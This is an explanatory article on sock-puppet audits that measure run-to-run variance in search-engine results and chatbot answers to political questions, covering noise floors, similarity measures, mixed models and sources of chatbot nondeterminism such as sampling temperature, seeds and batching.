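# Sock-puppet audits of run-to-run variance in chatbot answers to political questions

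## What a sock-puppet audit is and what repeated agents are for

A sock-puppet audit tests an online service from the outside. Researchers set up fake users, have each of them do something an ordinary person might do, such as type a question, and compare what comes back. A sock-puppet audit is one kind of algorithm audit. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), quoted in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), defines an algorithm audit as querying an algorithm repeatedly and systematically and observing its outputs to infer something about workings that the company keeps hidden.

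Researchers have used fake users to study search engines, video recommendations and social media feeds, and more recently chatbots that answer political questions. A chatbot can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so comparing two chatbots requires measuring how much each one's answers vary from run to run.

### From housing tests to fake users

The word "audit" here comes from audit studies, which economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014). In the job-market version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and count the replies. They assign the names at random, so a large enough gap in replies points to discrimination.

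Sandvig and colleagues proposed doing something similar to internet platforms, and described five designs.

| Design | What the researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the algorithm itself | Companies keep it secret, and code alone rarely shows what will happen with real data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask real users what they did and saw online, or have them share it | Users misremember, and nobody controls the conditions |
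| Scraping audit | Send repeated queries to the platform without acting like users | Without random assignment, causes are hard to establish |
| Sock-puppet audit | Have computer programs pose as users | It requires deception and may break the platform's terms or the law |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit people to act as testers | Paying testers costs money |

Later lists of audit methods differ a little, but they still include the sock puppet. Bandy's *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, counted 30 that used scraping, 16 that used crowdsourcing, 12 that used sock puppets and 4 that examined code (some audits combined methods). Code audits are still rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a review of 176 auditing studies that found only one in which researchers had read source code. When they audited the code that the social network X has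 published, they found 13 places where the running system depends on models, lists or settings missing from the release. They also point out that outside testing can establish that a system behaves in some way, but not why. The same limit applies to every chatbot audit that works only from answers.

Sandvig and colleagues expected US computer-crime law to make sock-puppet audits unworkable in many important cases. They preferred crowdsourcing, because a paid person using a website faces less legal risk than a script doing the same thing. The law has since become somewhat more permissive, at least in the United States, where researchers now rely on a court decision in *Sandvig v. Barr*.

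### What an agent does

The fake user in such an audit is called an agent. It is usually a script that controls a web browser. The script opens the service's page, types a prompt, waits for the answer, saves the text and the time, and clears the browser's history and cookies so that nothing carries over to the next question. A person following a fixed protocol can do the same job by hand, but more slowly.

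In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used agents that clicked, scrolled and typed as people do. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, the agents queried four search engines and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They collected roughly 4,360 pages of search results but only 205 chatbot answers. Of those answers, 128 were for the European election, across five countries, or about thirteen per chatbot and country. Those thirteen were split among several prompts, so they provide little evidence of how much either chatbot's answers to any one prompt vary.

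Agents no longer have to follow a fixed script. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, published by Morosini, Cen and colleagues in 2026, describes an audit of X with 1,120 accounts, run in November 2024. A language model, GPT-4o, decided from a written persona whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The researchers ran 20 accounts for each combination of persona and profile, and found more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one.

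In a classic audit, the testers differ in one respect, such as name or declared age, and the researchers look for a difference in treatment. With repeated agents, the auditor instead makes the agents as alike as possible and has them submit the same words at the same time, so any remaining differences cannot come from who the user is. This method has already proved useful in search-engine research, where Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *The Matter of Chance*, found that identical agents received different results from the same engine.

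### What happens in one run

A run is one submission of a prompt by one agent in a fresh conversation. The answer comes from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. For each position in the answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Because the probabilities depend on the tokens already chosen, a small early difference can change the rest of the answer, as when one run opens with "Yes" and another with "It depends".

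Most people use a language model through a chat interface, which is a web page or phone app where they type. Software developers can also use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send text to the model and get text back. The two routes can produce different answers because, in the chat interface, the company typically adds hidden instructions (the system prompt) and decides which version of the model will handle the question (routing). It may also let the model search the web or pass the answer through a filter. Here, "service" means the whole system the chat user interacts with, including the model and these other components.

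The choice between the API and the chat interface is therefore part of the audit's design. Under Sandvig and colleagues' definitions, querying a model through its API is a scraping audit, because no ordinary user approaches the platform that way. API queries are easier to automate and control. But an auditor who wants to know what voters are likely to read has to collect answers from the chat interface, or have some reason to believe that the API's answers match them.

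Personalisation is any tailoring of the answer to what the company knows about the user. Repeated agents should normally be unpersonalised, with no history, profile or memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that a temporary chat stays out of the user's history but can still use existing memories, custom instructions and plugins unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. Even then, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes. An auditor who opened temporary chats on a well-used personal account without choosing that setting could be measuring answers tailored to the auditor.

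Finally, a window is a period short enough to assume that the service does not change within it. Its length depends on the company, which can change the service without telling anyone. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) gave the same tasks to five chatbot configurations for 30 days and identified three changes in the services that left little or no trace in the interface.

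### Two answers about a ballot measure

Suppose a state is about to vote on a ballot measure (a proposal that citizens decide on directly) to cap yearly rent increases. Dana asks a chatbot whether the measure would make housing more affordable in her city, and it answers yes. Luis asks a different chatbot the same question, word for word, and it answers no. Comparing the answers, they would naturally conclude that the two chatbots lean different ways.

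That may be right, but their two answers hardly show it. Imagine that both chatbots behave identically, and that each gives a yes in 70% of runs and a no in the other 30%. The chance that Dana and Luis get conflicting answers is then

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

So they would disagree 42% of the time with no difference at all between the chatbots, and just as often if both had used the same one. Now imagine instead that Dana's chatbot gives a yes in 90% of runs and Luis's in only 10%. The chance of a conflict rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A conflict is about twice as likely in this second situation as in the first, which counts for something, but not for much. (Agreement would be weak evidence too. Chatbots with yes rates of 90% and 60% clearly differ, and yet single answers from them would match 58% of the time.)

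An auditor can tell the two situations apart by repeating the question. With 20 runs from each chatbot, the identical pair should produce around 14 yeses each, give or take a few, while the contrasting pair should produce around 18 and 2. This assumes that the runs are exchangeable, which means roughly that shuffling their order or labels would not change their joint probability. That assumption can fail in several ways.

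Run-to-run variance is the variation among a service's answers to one repeated prompt. A service's noise floor is the average difference between two of its own runs on the same question in the same window. In the example above, if a conflict counts as 1 and a match as 0, the noise floor is 0.42 for each of the identical chatbots and 0.18 for each of the contrasting ones. The excess difference is the average difference between two services minus the mean of their noise floors. It is 0.42 − 0.42 = 0 for the identical pair and 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 for the contrasting pair. The contrasting pair therefore has a systematic difference, which means that the two services' distributions of answers differ, rather than just two individual answers.

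Real chatbots can be much steadier than the invented ones. Vasilyev had the five configurations score 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, twice a day. Two different configurations gave the same action opposite signs in 4.3% of same-day pairs on average. Two runs of the same configuration did so in under 1% of pairs for the Claude models, 2.3% for Mistral and almost 4% for Gemini. Part of the 4.3% is therefore run-to-run variation, which a reader might mistake for disagreement between chatbots without the repeated runs. Gemini's rate is about half the highest rate for any pair of different configurations (7.3%).

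These are probably low estimates of what separate users would encounter, because the two runs each day were back to back and listed the actions in the same order. Averages also hide the questions on which scores were divided. Of all the scores Vasilyev collected on the expanded use of parole and asylum admissions, 54% were positive, 29% were negative and 17% were zero.

### Why chance matters in politics

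AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 21% of 2,140 US adults polled in late September 2026 had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. AP-NORC describes that share as few. In a group of 1,000 adults, it would be about 210 people. If all 210 asked the question about rents, and the answer came out as no in 30% of runs, about 63 would read the opposite of what the other 147 read, despite having done nothing differently. Urman and colleagues call the equivalent effect in search results an information inequality. It can arise even in a service with no political lean.

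It is harder to say how much a single answer affects a vote. In one set of experiments, researchers instructed chatbots to argue for a side. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary, reports that the effect reached double digits on a scale from 0 to 100 for a Massachusetts ballot measure. The measure concerned legalising psychedelics, and about 500 people took part in that experiment, according to Scientific American; for US presidential candidates the shift was only a couple of points. Those chatbots were trying to persuade people over a whole conversation, so an ordinary one-off answer presumably has less effect.

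Chance also affects what the public hears about chatbots. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have been getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Whether a given mistake turns up in every run or in one run out of ten matters to a company or a regulator, but a tester who asks only once cannot tell which is the case.

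Tests for political lean have the same problem. Suppose a tester asks each of two identical chatbots the same 50 questions once, and on every question each chatbot gives its usual answer in 90% of runs and the politically opposite answer in 10%. On average, the two will disagree on nine questions. If they disagree on exactly nine, the probability that one of them will, by chance, give the more left-wing answer on at least seven of those is slightly more than one in six.

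## How search-engine audits separate chance from systematic difference

Researchers who study search engines faced the same problem well before today's chatbots existed. When two people search for the same words and get different results, the engine may have tailored the results to each person, or they may differ for reasons unrelated to either of them. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2013) presented a method for distinguishing these two cases, and later audits have borrowed from it, simplified it or objected to it.

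### One user and two controls

Hannak and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States with Google accounts and paid them $2 each. Each person's browser automatically ran 80 searches through a server the researchers controlled. For each search, the server started two scripts. Each script logged in to a fresh Google account with almost no history and ran the same search at the same moment.

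Each search produced three pages of results, one for the real user and two for the controls. A difference between the user's page and a control's page could come from personalisation or chance. A difference between the two controls' pages could only come from chance, because the researchers had set up the controls identically. They therefore subtracted the difference between the controls from the difference between user and control. As an invented example, if the link in a given position differed between user and control in 25% of searches, and between the two controls in 13%, personalisation would account for the remaining 12 percentage points.

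In the real data, the remainder averaged 11.7 points across all positions on the page. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) published a longer version of the study under the same title, which added 100 Bing users and found a remainder of 15.8 points. The usual summary is that 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results differed because of personalisation. Both figures already exclude noise, so the raw differences were larger. Personalisation was weaker at the top of the page than further down, and on Google most of it reflected the user's location.

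Hannák and colleagues say at one point that Bing personalises more than Google, but elsewhere they warn against comparing engines at all, since engines may cover a topic differently. Another problem with the comparison is that the Bing and Google users were different people.

The subtraction also assumes that a real user's results are about as noisy as a fresh account's. The researchers could duplicate a control but not a real user, so they could not measure how much two runs by the same user would have differed. The assumption seems reasonable, and they found that personalised results changed no more from day to day than unpersonalised ones. The excess difference does not need this assumption, because it uses a noise floor from each side.

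### Where the noise came from

Identical searches can return different pages for several reasons, and Hannak and colleagues tried to remove as many of them as they could before measuring the remaining differences.

| Source of noise | What happens | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Index updates | The engine keeps adding and dropping web pages | Ran each search from all accounts at the same time |
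| Distributed servers | Data centres hold slightly different copies of the index | Sent all traffic to one Google address |
| Location | The engine guesses where a user is from the internet (IP) address | Searched from neighbouring addresses |
| Carry-over | One search influences the next | Waited 11 minutes between searches |
| A/B tests | The company shows altered results to some visitors to see what they click | Could not prevent this, so measured it with the second control |

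Carry-over was the least obvious of these. When the researchers searched for "test" and then for "touring", Google included results about Turing tests, and only about seven of the ten results matched those from searching for "touring" alone. The effect disappeared after ten minutes. It also occurred for users without a Google account, but Hannák and colleagues did not find it on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

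These precautions make the comparison cleaner, but they also lower the measured noise floor below the variation ordinary people would see. Two neighbours who search an hour apart, and whose requests go to different data centres, get all the noise that the researchers removed. The low figure is the right one to subtract, since the users and the controls had the same precautions, but it understates how much Google's results vary by chance in everyday use.

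The researchers then applied the same logic to accounts they had created. To test whether Google tailors results by gender, they made a male account, a female account, one marked "other", and a second female account as the control. Each account ran 120 searches a day for a week. The difference between the two female accounts' results showed how much variation to expect from chance, and the male account's results differed from theirs by no more than that. Of the traits they tested, including age, browser and search history, only location and being logged in made a measurable difference.

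The noise floor also depends on the question. In *Location, Location, Location*, Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues (2015) ran 240 Google searches from 59 simulated locations, running each search twice at the same moment from each place. Even identical searches for local things such as "school" gave very noisy results, while searches for politicians' names or controversial topics such as abortion were much less noisy. For those political searches, the differences between locations were so close to the noise floor that Kliman-Silver and colleagues did not attribute them to personalisation. They also found Google noisier than in the earlier study. An auditor therefore can't subtract a noise floor taken from another paper or a different set of questions.

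### Is one control enough?

Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, recruited 187 people and used a browser extension to run political searches in two windows at once, a normal one and, as the control, a private one that ignored the user's cookies. They could measure the difference between user and control, but without a second private window they could not measure how far two controls would have differed.

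Urman and colleagues doubted that even a second control would be enough, because noise might not affect all identical agents equally and two could give a misleading picture. If an engine running an A/B test shows an altered page to 10% of visitors, the chance that two controls land in the same group, and so appear to show no noise, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With 16 controls, the chance that they all land in the same group falls to about 0.19.

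How much this matters depends on how often the engine reassigns visitors to test groups. If it reassigns them for every search, the random differences average out over hundreds of users and thousands of searches, and Hannak and colleagues' overall figure is probably sound. If an account stays in one group for weeks, as often happens in A/B tests, a pair of controls amounts to a single random draw, however many searches it runs. The made-up accounts are more exposed to this problem than the 200 real users because they have only one pair of controls per trait.

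Urman and colleagues used no real users in their own audit, so every agent was a control. They rented 100 virtual machines (simulated computers in a data centre) from Amazon in Frankfurt, all built from the same software image. Each machine ran Chrome and Firefox, and each browser counted as one agent, for a total of 200. They divided the agents among six engines (Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex), with 32 or 33 agents per engine, about half in each browser. A few agents dropped out, mostly because Yandex's bot detection blocked them.

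On 26 February 2020, about a week before the Super Tuesday primaries, the agents searched for "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders". All agents started each search at the same moment and collected at least the top 50 results, which took under three minutes. They began a new search every seven minutes and cleared their browsers in between. Hannak and colleagues had seen carry-over between Google searches over ten minutes, so the design relied on clearing the browsers to prevent it. Any remaining carry-over should have affected all of an engine's agents alike, because they ran the same searches at the same time.

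The researchers ran their searches about American elections from Frankfurt because they worried that any one American region would lean towards one party and that the engines might adjust for it. They could not afford to use several regions. Their results therefore describe what an English-language search returned in Germany.

The same team ran a companion audit on the same day, in which 200 agents searched for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese on the same six engines (Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa, 2020, *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*).

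### How alike are two lists of links?

Both 2020 audits measured how similar two pages of results are. The simpler of their two measures is the Jaccard index, which is the number of links that appear in both lists divided by the number of different links in the two lists together. It runs from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same links). Two lists of ten that share eight links contain 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 different links, so their Jaccard index is 8/12 = 0.67. This is lower than the 80% of links that each list shares with the other, because the unshared links from both lists count in the denominator. Lists of ten that share nine links score 9/11 = 0.82.

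The Jaccard index ignores the order of results, but people mostly read from the top. Robertson and colleagues cite long-running studies in which the top three results got more than half of the clicks. They argue that a good measure should give more weight to a change at the top than to one further down, which neither the Jaccard index nor a plain count of moved links does.

Rank-biased overlap does. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced it for comparing lists that may be incomplete or share only some items. One starts with the first link in each list, then takes the first two, then the first three, and so on. At each depth *d* the agreement, A(*d*), is the number of shared links divided by *d*. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of all these agreements:

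RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

The researcher picks p, a number between 0 and 1. With a low p, the weights shrink quickly and the top few links account for most of the sum. Real lists are finite, so the researcher usually has to extend the sum by assuming that agreement stays at its last value.

If the eight links that the two lists of ten share are in the same positions in both, how much the lists differ depends only on where the unshared links are.

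| Position of the two unshared links | Jaccard index | RBO, p = 0.95 | RBO, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth and tenth | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| First and second | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

Urman and colleagues used both of these values of p, and calculated the Jaccard index for the top ten results and for the whole list. They misdescribe rank-biased overlap, writing that the agreement at each depth is a Jaccard index, which would be 0.67 at depth ten in this example. Under the standard definition, which Corsi and Urbano (2024) give in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, the agreement is 8/10. If Urman and colleagues also used the Jaccard index in their calculation of rank-biased overlap, their values for partly overlapping lists are too low.

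The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. In the study with real users, the users' Google searches had to travel unencrypted while the controls' searches were encrypted, so Hannák and colleagues tested whether encryption affected the results. Two encrypted browsers had an average Jaccard index, which measures overlap in the links shown, of 0.998 and an order correlation of 0.88 (where 1 means the same order). An unencrypted and an encrypted browser scored 0.95 and 0.79. The researchers concluded that noise caused more variation than encryption did. This is narrowly true for the order of links, where noise lowered the score by 0.12 and encryption lowered it by another 0.09. But encryption had the larger effect on which links appeared, lowering the score by 0.048, compared with 0.002 for noise.

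This also affects the 11.7-point figure. Both controls were encrypted, so subtracting their difference could not remove an effect of encryption, and some of the apparent personalisation on Google may be due to encryption instead. The researchers call their figure a lower bound because Google switched off some personalisation for unencrypted searches. That would make the figure too low rather than too high, and it's hard to say which effect was bigger.

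### What the 2020 audits found

Urman and colleagues compared results for the query "us elections" across all 15 pairs of engines, using four measures in two browsers. Of the resulting 120 average similarities, 115 were below 0.35. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo were the most similar, with a Jaccard index of about 0.49 over the whole list, or roughly 33 shared links out of 50. Google and Bing had an index of about 0.13, or roughly 11 shared links.

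Agents using the same search engine also got different results. The table shows the average similarity between the results of two agents that both searched for "us elections" in Chrome, calculated from the models in the study's supplement.

| Engine | Jaccard, whole list | Jaccard, top ten | RBO, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Baidu | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Google | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
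| DuckDuckGo | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Bing | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Yandex | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Every engine's results varied between agents in some way. Yahoo gave all its Chrome agents the same top ten results, but not always in the same order, and its Firefox agents did not all get the same ten. Still, chance explains little of the gap between Google and Bing, which is too large to plausibly come from which agents were picked. Measured as 1 minus the Jaccard index over the whole list of results, the difference was 0.07 between two Google agents, 0.17 between two Bing agents, and 0.87 between a Google agent and a Bing agent.

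Two DuckDuckGo agents using Chrome usually shared most of their 50 links but saw rather different ones at the top. For "joe biden", two DuckDuckGo agents had an average rank-biased overlap (p = 0.8) of 0.49 in Chrome and 0.55 in Firefox. A Google agent and a Bing agent scored 0.59 on the same search, so their top results were more alike than those of two DuckDuckGo agents.

The difference between browsers on DuckDuckGo was also statistically significant, and Chrome users got more shuffled results. An auditor who didn't expect the browser to matter, and used Chrome for one engine and Firefox for another, would have mistaken part of the browser's effect for a difference between engines.

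The coronavirus audit had similar results. Different engines had less than 25% similarity on every measure, except for DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which shared almost half of their results. Google and Bing each kept their own top ten fairly constant and varied the results below it, while Yahoo and Baidu each returned much the same links in varying order. Results for "coronavirus" also varied more than results for "us elections". Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that an engine may experiment more on a new topic because it has little record of what users click on, but they could not check this from outside.

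Stability also differed between politicians. When Urman and colleagues compared agents on the same engine, the results for "donald trump" were less stable than those for the two Democrats on three of four measures. With rank-biased overlap at p = 0.8, the average similarity was about 0.79 for Trump, 0.85 for Sanders and 0.90 for Biden. On the fourth measure, the Jaccard index over the whole list, Trump's results were very slightly the most stable. The set of links was therefore about as constant for him as for the others, and the instability was mostly near the top of the list.

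The audit used one search phrase per politician, so it can show that these three phrases differed in stability on that day, but it gives no reason to think the difference has to do with party. Trump was the sitting president, and the engines presumably had more fresh news about him to rank, which could explain the difference.

### Why 120 pairs are not 120 observations

Each engine had about 16 agents per browser. Sixteen agents form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs (the match with the 120 similarities above is a coincidence). These pairs all come from only 16 pages of results, so they provide less data than 120 independent comparisons would.

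Suppose 15 agents receive the same page and a sixteenth, because of a glitch, receives a page with nothing in common with it. The 15 pairs that include the sixteenth agent have a similarity of 0 and the other 105 have a similarity of 1, so the average is 105/120 = 0.875. Treating the pairs as independent observations would count one odd page as 15 separate disagreements.

Urman and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a mixed model, a kind of regression that allows for units that turn up again and again in the data. In simplified form, it describes each pair like this:

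similarity = average for that engine and browser + effect of the first agent + effect of the second agent + effect of the two machines + remainder

If one agent's page was unusual, the model can attribute the low similarity of all that agent's pairs to the agent. The model also has a term for the machines because each machine ran two agents, so several pairs of agents came from the same two machines.

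This makes a real difference to the uncertainty. For the top ten links on "us elections", the agent effects account for about 77% of the variation that engine and browser leave unexplained. Baidu had exactly 16 Chrome agents, and the model puts their average similarity at 0.89 with a standard error of 0.055. Treating the 120 pairs as independent, with the same total variation, would give a standard error of about 0.022, which is far too confident. (Even 0.055 is probably a little small, because the model gives an agent two unrelated effects, one for when it comes first in a pair and one for when it comes second.)

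The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, so the problem gets worse in bigger audits. In the coronavirus audit, Makhortykh and colleagues compared 19,900 pairs made from 200 agents. A similar problem arises without pairs when one person contributes many searches. Hannák and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which assumes independent observations, although each user had run 80 searches. Their p-values were below 0.0001 at every position on the page, so their overall conclusion probably still holds, but the p-values are too small.

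In the 2020 audit, each agent ran each search only once, so a mixed model can't distinguish an unusual page that any agent could have received by chance from one that appeared because the engine always treated that agent's machine differently. To tell these apart, each agent would have to run each search several times.

### When supposedly identical agents are not

All of this depends on the agents being alike in every way that could affect the search results. Urman and colleagues gave their agents the same software, data centre and starting times. Only the IP addresses had to differ, since each machine needs its own. The addresses all came from the same range, so the researchers expected no effect, but they list the difference as a limitation.

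When Hannak and colleagues sent searches through 22 machines rented from Amazon in Virginia, nine of them got pages full of British links and the other 13 got none. The nine all belonged to one block of addresses, and the researchers' best guess was that a database of address locations wrongly placed that block in the United Kingdom. They stopped using Amazon's machines for this purpose. An auditor who had used one machine from each group as a pair of controls would have measured a very high noise floor. If the auditor had instead run one search engine's agents from the first group and a rival's from the second, the effect of the addresses would have looked like a large difference between the engines.

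If Google's agents had searched in the morning and Bing's in the evening, a news story that broke at noon would look like a difference between the engines. Starting all searches together prevents this, but it also confines the audit to a single moment, and adding agents doesn't remove that limit.

The clearest example is Yahoo. Among the 20 results it returned most often for "bernie sanders", around 40% (eight links) led to sites connected with his campaign, compared with 10% (two) for Biden and 5% (one) for Trump. Many agents received these results, so one agent's unusual results cannot explain the difference. It might well have been a bias towards Sanders, but it might also have come from an experiment Yahoo was running that week or something the campaign had just published, and it could have disappeared within days. Urman and colleagues call it a potential bias and add that a snapshot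 of one day cannot show whether it was systematic.

Search results change a good deal from one day to the next. Hannak and colleagues compared each account's results with its own results from the day before and found an average Jaccard index of about 0.9, roughly the same as between accounts in different American states (0.91). Searches about politics and news changed the most. To find out whether Yahoo really favoured Sanders, the researchers would have needed to run the same agents, or even a much smaller group of them, on several days.

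## Why a chatbot answers the same question differently

Chatbots are designed to choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Some of the variation is also a side effect of how the systems run, like most of the noise in search results.

If Dana asks a chatbot whether a cap on rent increases would make housing more affordable in her city, the service puts its hidden system prompt before her question, may add saved notes about her, and chooses a model to handle the request. The model may search the web. It then produces an answer one token at a time, on a server that is also handling other people's questions. Any of these steps can make her answer differ from the one Luis gets, even if he asks the same chatbot in the same words. The random choice of tokens affects nearly every run.

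### Choosing tokens at random

The probabilities for the next token start out as scores, called logits. The software converts them with the softmax formula, which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write as

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In the formula, zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all possible tokens.

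If Dana's answer can only begin with "Yes" or "No", and "Yes" scores 1 higher, then at T = 1 the odds in favour of "Yes" are e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1. That gives "Yes" a probability of 73% and "No" 27%. At T = 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the score gap to 2, which raises the odds to 7.39 to 1 and changes the probabilities to 88% and 12%. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

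For the first word, the noise floor is 0.39 at T = 1, 0.21 at T = 0.5 and 0 at T = 0, even though the scores are the same in all three cases.

The first token also influences the rest of the answer. Suppose that 95% of the answers that begin with "Yes" end up favouring the measure, compared with 5% of those that begin with "No". The first draw then largely determines which side the answer takes, and the later draws, even if there are hundreds, mostly affect wording and examples. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a draw during that reasoning can have this effect earlier, in text that the user may never see.

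Setting the temperature (T) to 0 removes the randomness but can badly distort a comparison. Two chatbots that begin with "Yes" in 51% and 49% of runs at T = 1 are practically identical, with an excess difference of 0.0004. At T = 0, the first always answers yes and the second always answers no, so the excess difference is 1. Setting T to 0 can also hide a real difference, since chatbots with yes rates of 90% and 60% would both always answer yes. Voters get their answers at whatever temperature the company has chosen, so an audit of what voters read should use that temperature.

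### What a seed fixes

Software usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.731. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "Yes" if the number is below 0.731. A seed whose first draw is 0.735 will give "No" every time. But if the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.737, the same seed will give "Yes". Fixing the seed therefore guarantees an auditor the same answer only if the probabilities also stay the same.

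OpenAI introduced a seed setting for developers in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), but promised only that outputs would be mostly consistent. It also began returning with each answer a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI alters the configuration behind the model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, describes the seed as a best effort and warns that longer answers are generally less repeatable.

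OpenAI seems to be phasing out the seed setting. The company still explains it in *Advanced usage*, but has archived the 2023 instructions. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface, Chat Completions, and that the newer Responses interface has no such setting. OpenAI directs developers to Responses if they want to use GPT-6.

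The lack of a fixed seed does little harm to this kind of audit. Twenty runs with the same seed would be nearly identical, which would hide the variation the auditor wants to measure.

### Who can still set the temperature

Consumer chat interfaces generally have no temperature control. Developers could long set it through the API, but many current models no longer allow this.

| Model | What happens to a custom temperature |
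|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Developers have to leave it out |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Causes an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Apparently still works |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | The service ignores it |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Deprecated; Google tells developers to remove it |

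The GPT-6 rules come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. They may not apply to the GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026 with a separate migration guide. Anthropic documents the error for the two Opus models, and the Haiku warning is in its *Claude Platform release notes*. The Sonnet 4.6 entry is an inference from a November note about watermarks, in which Anthropic mentions requests to that model with a non-default temperature.

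Google describes the change to the older Gemini model in *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and the change to the newer one in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*. Ignoring a setting is worse for an auditor than rejecting it. An auditor who set the temperature to 0 on Gemini 3.6 Flash would get no error and might blame the varying answers on a hardware fault when ordinary sampling caused them.

Researchers cannot always control a model's temperature. In September 2026, *Specification Before Generation* (2026) requested temperature 0 from five companies, but two did not accept the setting, so their models ran at the default. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash ran at temperature 0 but GPT-5-mini had no adjustable temperature, so the researchers did not compare how random the two models were.

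*Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent no temperature or seed to any of its five services and recorded the defaults as unknown because the companies do not disclose them. This is often the right choice for a political audit, because the hidden temperature is part of the service people use, and an auditor can measure how much the answers vary without knowing the temperature.

### Noise from other people's questions

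At temperature 0, identical requests should in theory produce identical answers. They often don't, and the cause is rounding.

Computers store most of the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of addition. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model does an enormous number of additions for each token, so a different order can slightly change the scores.

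In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines traced run-to-run variation to batching. A popular explanation had been that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. The company tested this by repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

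A server processes several users' requests in one batch because this uses the hardware more efficiently. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add up the pieces. This changes the order of addition. Dana's scores therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although nothing from their questions enters her answer.

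To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the original.

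The noise floor here depends on what one compares. Two whole texts picked at random would differ more than 92% of the time. The birthplaces they give would differ in wording about 1.6% of the time, and never in substance, since Queens is part of New York City.

Language models can answer the same question differently even at settings meant to make their output repeatable. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each set ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher in its best run than in its worst.

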